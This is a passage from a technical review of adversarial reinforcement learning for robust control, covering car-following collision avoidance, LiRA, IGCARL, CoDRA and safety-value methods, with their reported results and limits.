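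Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained a policy for this situation. It observes the gaps ahead and behind, and the speed and acceleration of all three vehicles. A collision costs it a large penalty, for example 3,000. In every other round it earns

C − f₁/A − f₂/B,

where A and B are the gaps in front and behind after small adjustments, f₁ and f₂ are weights, and C is a constant. If the total room A + B is fixed, this reward is highest when A/B = √(f₁/f₂), so equal weights put the car midway between its neighbours. (The study's final formula has this ratio upside down, which makes no difference when the weights are equal.)

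The policy was compared with a conventional rule that brakes at 7.5 m/s² once the time to collision with the lead vehicle falls below 1.4 seconds. A gap of less than 2 m counted as a collision.

| Scenario | Conventional rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| A truck cuts in behind the ego vehicle as the lead vehicle brakes | collision | no collision |
| A car cuts in ahead, with a truck behind | collision | no collision |
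| The lead vehicle brakes hard, with a truck behind | collision | no collision |
| The lead vehicle brakes hard, with a car behind | no collision | no collision |
| Several learned vehicles between a braking car and a truck | not tested | no collision |

The third and fourth scenarios differ only in the vehicle behind, so they are the clearest evidence that hard braking caused the crash. The same response was safe in front of a car but unsafe in front of a truck with weaker brakes. In the first scenario, the learned policy accelerated to get away from the truck while the lead vehicle was braking, then braked harder later.

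Chen and colleagues then ran 40,000 simulations, 100 for each combination of 20 braking strengths for the lead vehicle and 20 for the vehicle behind. The conventional rule avoided a collision in 36.77 per cent of cases and the learned policy in 99 per cent. Hard braking may explain only part of this difference, because the conventional rule also reacts late. When the ego and lead vehicles travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 7.5 m/s² from 18 m ahead, the time to collision drops below 1.4 seconds only after 1.2 seconds of braking. If both vehicles started at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle can no longer avoid a crash at that point, even with full braking. Chen and colleagues' totals do not separate front and rear collisions.

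The experiment deliberately made collisions a large part of training, with a lead vehicle that began emergency braking after 1 to 1.5 seconds. The tests were all simulations and did not cover long stretches of ordinary traffic, and the policy's reward contains no term for speed. The experiment therefore shows that harder braking can be less safe, but not whether this policy is over-cautious.

### Limiting the adversary's strength

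If an overly strong adversary makes the policy too cautious, the designer can limit the adversary's strength. A fixed limit is hard to choose because the same push may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. *LiRA* (Light-Robust Adversary; Kobayashi, 2024) adjusts the strength automatically.

The method belongs to model-based reinforcement learning. The robot learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and then plans its actions with that model. The adversary disturbs the robot so as to make the predictions worse. LiRA trains two versions of the model, one that receives the disturbance d as an input and one that does not, and limits how much worse the second may be:

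−ln p(s′, r | s, a) ≤ −ln p(s′, r | s, a, d) + ρ.

Here p is the probability density that the model assigns to what actually happened, and ρ is the tolerance, which the designer chooses. The experiments set ρ to 1.5, which allows the model without the disturbance to assign a density about 4.5 times lower. The algorithm draws the adversary back towards ordinary noise if the difference exceeds ρ, and gives it more freedom if the difference is smaller.

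Kobayashi tested this on a simulated worm-like robot that had to crawl forwards while the adversary moved two, three or four joints in the robot's tail. The score below combines performance under ordinary noise and under stronger disturbances. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | 2 disturbed joints | 3 disturbed joints | 4 disturbed joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | −1,044 | −768 | −556 |
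| Adversary at full strength | −994 | −759 | −394 |
| LiRA | −689 | −553 | −360 |

Robots trained against the full adversary performed about the same at every level of disturbance, but they did poorly even under ordinary noise. LiRA lost less performance in ordinary conditions, but its scores varied widely between training runs, and its lead with four disturbed joints was small compared with that variation. As intended, the algorithm restrained the adversary more when the adversary controlled more joints and could do more harm.

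Kobayashi also trained a real four-legged robot without a simulator. For the first half of the training, LiRA kept the disturbances weak, and the robot learned to hold its position, so it lost its balance under a force close to its own weight. By the end of training, it had learned to step in the direction of the push. Data collection took 80 minutes of the robot's internal time, but the whole experiment lasted more than six hours. When Kobayashi extended data collection to 120 minutes, the disturbances grew stronger, the robot fell more often, and the algorithm was too slow to restrain the adversary again.

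LiRA requires the designer to search for a suitable tolerance by hand. It also assumes that the policy should not yet face disturbances that are hard to predict. This assumption could cause problems in driving, where no one appears to have tested LiRA. A sudden full stop by the lead vehicle is hard to predict before it begins, so the algorithm might weaken an event that the policy has to survive. A designer who has a specific worst case in mind would have to check that training still includes it.

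### Rewarding the adversary only for collisions

An adversary that earns the opposite of the driver's reward may focus on making the car slow or uncomfortable. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (IGCARL), which instead rewards the adversary only for collisions. The driver earns its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 for a collision. The two rewards no longer add up to zero, so the game is *general-sum*.

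The adversary falsifies the driving policy's observations and does not alter the other vehicles. In each round, it chooses a target acceleration for the car. An algorithm then searches for a small change to the observation that makes the policy choose an acceleration close to the target. The adversary learns to plan several such changes in a row, since a series of small errors can lead to a crash that no single error would cause.

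Two constraints are meant to preserve ordinary driving. The first limits the collision risk, as estimated by the adversary, of the actions the policy chooses when the observations are correct. The second requires the policy to choose similar actions whether the observations are correct or falsified. The algorithm gives each constraint a penalty weight, which rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when it complies.

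Fan and colleagues tested the method on a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They compared it with SAC, a standard learning algorithm; a version of SAC with a safety constraint; and DARRL, an earlier method that trains against attacks planned one step at a time. The table gives the collision rates over 200 test episodes. The attack limit is the largest change the adversary may make to any observed value.

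| Attack limit | SAC | SAC with safety constraint | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 64.6% | 83.3% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

Without an attack, IGCARL drove at an average of 12.57 m/s, compared with 13.12 m/s for SAC with a safety constraint. It was about 4 per cent slower, although Fan and colleagues put the difference at 2.5 per cent. In exchange for this small loss of speed, IGCARL crashed much less often under the stronger attacks. Under the weakest attack it crashed more often than SAC, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

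Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL raised the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent, a relative increase. Under the strongest attack, success rose from 68.2 to 87.2 per cent, or by 19 percentage points.

Both DARRL and IGCARL crashed less often under the strongest attack than under the middle one, which is odd. An adversary with a higher limit can also choose smaller changes, so a perfect one would never do worse against the same policy. Either the policies differed between the rows, or the adversary failed to find the best attacks.

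The experiments also do not remove the constraints one at a time, so they don't show which of them preserved the car's speed. For injected emergencies, the second constraint could be harmful, because a policy that learns to ignore small changes in the lead vehicle's reported speed may brake too late.

### Making the adversary pay for its force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary without a limit or a bonus. Their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), has the adversary maximise

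J₁/J₂,

where J₁ is the total cost that the controller incurs and J₂ is the total of the squared disturbances, both discounted over time. If the adversary doubles its force, J₂ quadruples, so the stronger push pays only if it more than quadruples the cost. The controller still tries to reduce its cost as usual.

To train the two networks, Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio. The adversary then follows the gradient

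∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂,

so it compares the percentage increase in cost with the percentage increase in squared force. The method needs no extra weight to balance the two.

CoDRA was tested on balancing tasks with one and two pendulums, with 20 policies trained per method. On the two-pendulum task, where a fall ends the episode and adds a penalty, its cost without any disturbance was about one thirtieth of the cost under ordinary training. Under a constant push of strength 4, CoDRA's policies fell in 8 per cent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for the five main competing methods. At strength 6, which was more than the adversary could apply in training, they fell in 78 per cent and the others in 87 to 100 per cent.

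Training with random pushes and no adversary also worked better than ordinary training here, but it did worse than CoDRA under every push. When Lee and Lee changed the pendulums' masses instead, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. With a light lower pendulum and a heavy upper one, it was significantly worse than Tessler and colleagues' takeover method.

The advantage disappeared with a single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode. Lower costs are better.

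| Training method | No disturbance | Strongest push | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Hostile adversary without restraint | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Takeovers with a probability of 0.1 | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Without a disturbance, CoDRA's average cost was three times that of ordinary training, and CoDRA handled the strongest push no better. The takeovers increased the ordinary cost sevenfold. Tessler and colleagues had also found that takeovers did worse than ordinary training on a single pendulum.

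Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most when an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage to training. The ratio suggests a related explanation. If a push of strength w raises the cost from c to c + k·w², the ratio is c/w² + k, which is largest for the weakest pushes, so training gives the adversary little incentive to push at all. The adversary gains from pushing harder only where the cost rises faster than the square of the force, for example where a slightly stronger push makes the pendulum fall. The algorithm adds a constant to each denominator, which weakens this effect but probably does not remove it.

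In car-following, such an adversary might search for the gentlest braking that still causes a crash. This would be useful training for the policy, but Lee and Lee tested only pendulums. They also do not prove any guarantee, and their method requires a positive cost, so a designer would have to rewrite a driving reward that can be positive or negative.

### Demanding caution only near the boundary

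Some policies are over-cautious because their objective always favours a larger safety margin, however large it already is. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) separates the question of which states are recoverable from that of how to drive within them.

They begin with a function h(x) that measures how far a state x is from violating the safety rule. In car-following, h could be the gap. The safety value V(x) is the smallest value of h that ever occurs after x if the controller does its best to stay safe and the adversary does its worst. It satisfies

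V(x) = min{h(x), max_u min_a V(x′)},

where u is the controller's action, a is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. The recoverable states are those with V(x) ≥ 0. Li and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it leads steadily to the largest possible set of such states.

This calculation produces the safest policy, which stays as far from danger as it can. A car following it would keep falling back, because a larger gap always means a larger V. Li and colleagues therefore train a second policy to maximise ordinary reward, with the single constraint that its action must keep the safety value at zero or above.

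For example, if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s with equal brakes and a gap of 40 m, holding speed for one second leaves a safety value of 15 m, while accelerating leaves −15 m. The second policy may therefore hold its speed or brake, and it will hold its speed if that earns more reward. The shields of Prebet and colleagues apply a similar test on the road, but this policy learns during training which actions are permitted.

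In a first test, Li and colleagues used a simple moving object that had to stop before reaching a wall. The controller could accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit, and the adversary could counteract half of that. From a speed of 1, the object needs half a unit of distance to stop without an adversary and a full unit with one, so the extra half unit of caution is necessary. The networks learned a set of recoverable states that closely matched the exact solution.

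They then trained a cart to reach a target quickly while keeping a pole nearly upright, and a simulated drone to fly in a circle within a permitted range of heights. In both tasks the adversary could apply half the controller's maximum force. By the end of training, the policies did not violate the safety rule under the learned adversary, while two other safe-learning methods violated it substantially. Despite this added protection, the policies earned about as much reward as those of the other methods when there were no disturbances.

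This is the most direct remedy, because it defines the necessary caution before training the policy. But it depends on the limits the designer sets for the disturbance. If the adversary is stronger than anything in the real world, the recoverable set becomes too small and the policy avoids states that are safe. Li and colleagues also report many violations during training, so a car would have to learn in a simulator.

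The results are weaker than the theory in two respects. Li and colleagues tested their policies against the adversary from training, and a new adversary might have found other failures. Their algorithm for large problems also uses a single penalty weight to enforce the safety condition on average over many states, so a large margin in some states could in principle offset a violation in others.

The method was not tested on driving. For two cars in a single lane, the safe-distance formula already gives the recoverable states, so a designer does not need to learn them. Learning them could be more useful when a truck is following as well. In the earlier example with gaps of 12 m, the ego vehicle has to brake at between 5.2 and 7.1 m/s², and a policy that knows both limits would not treat the hardest braking as the safest choice.
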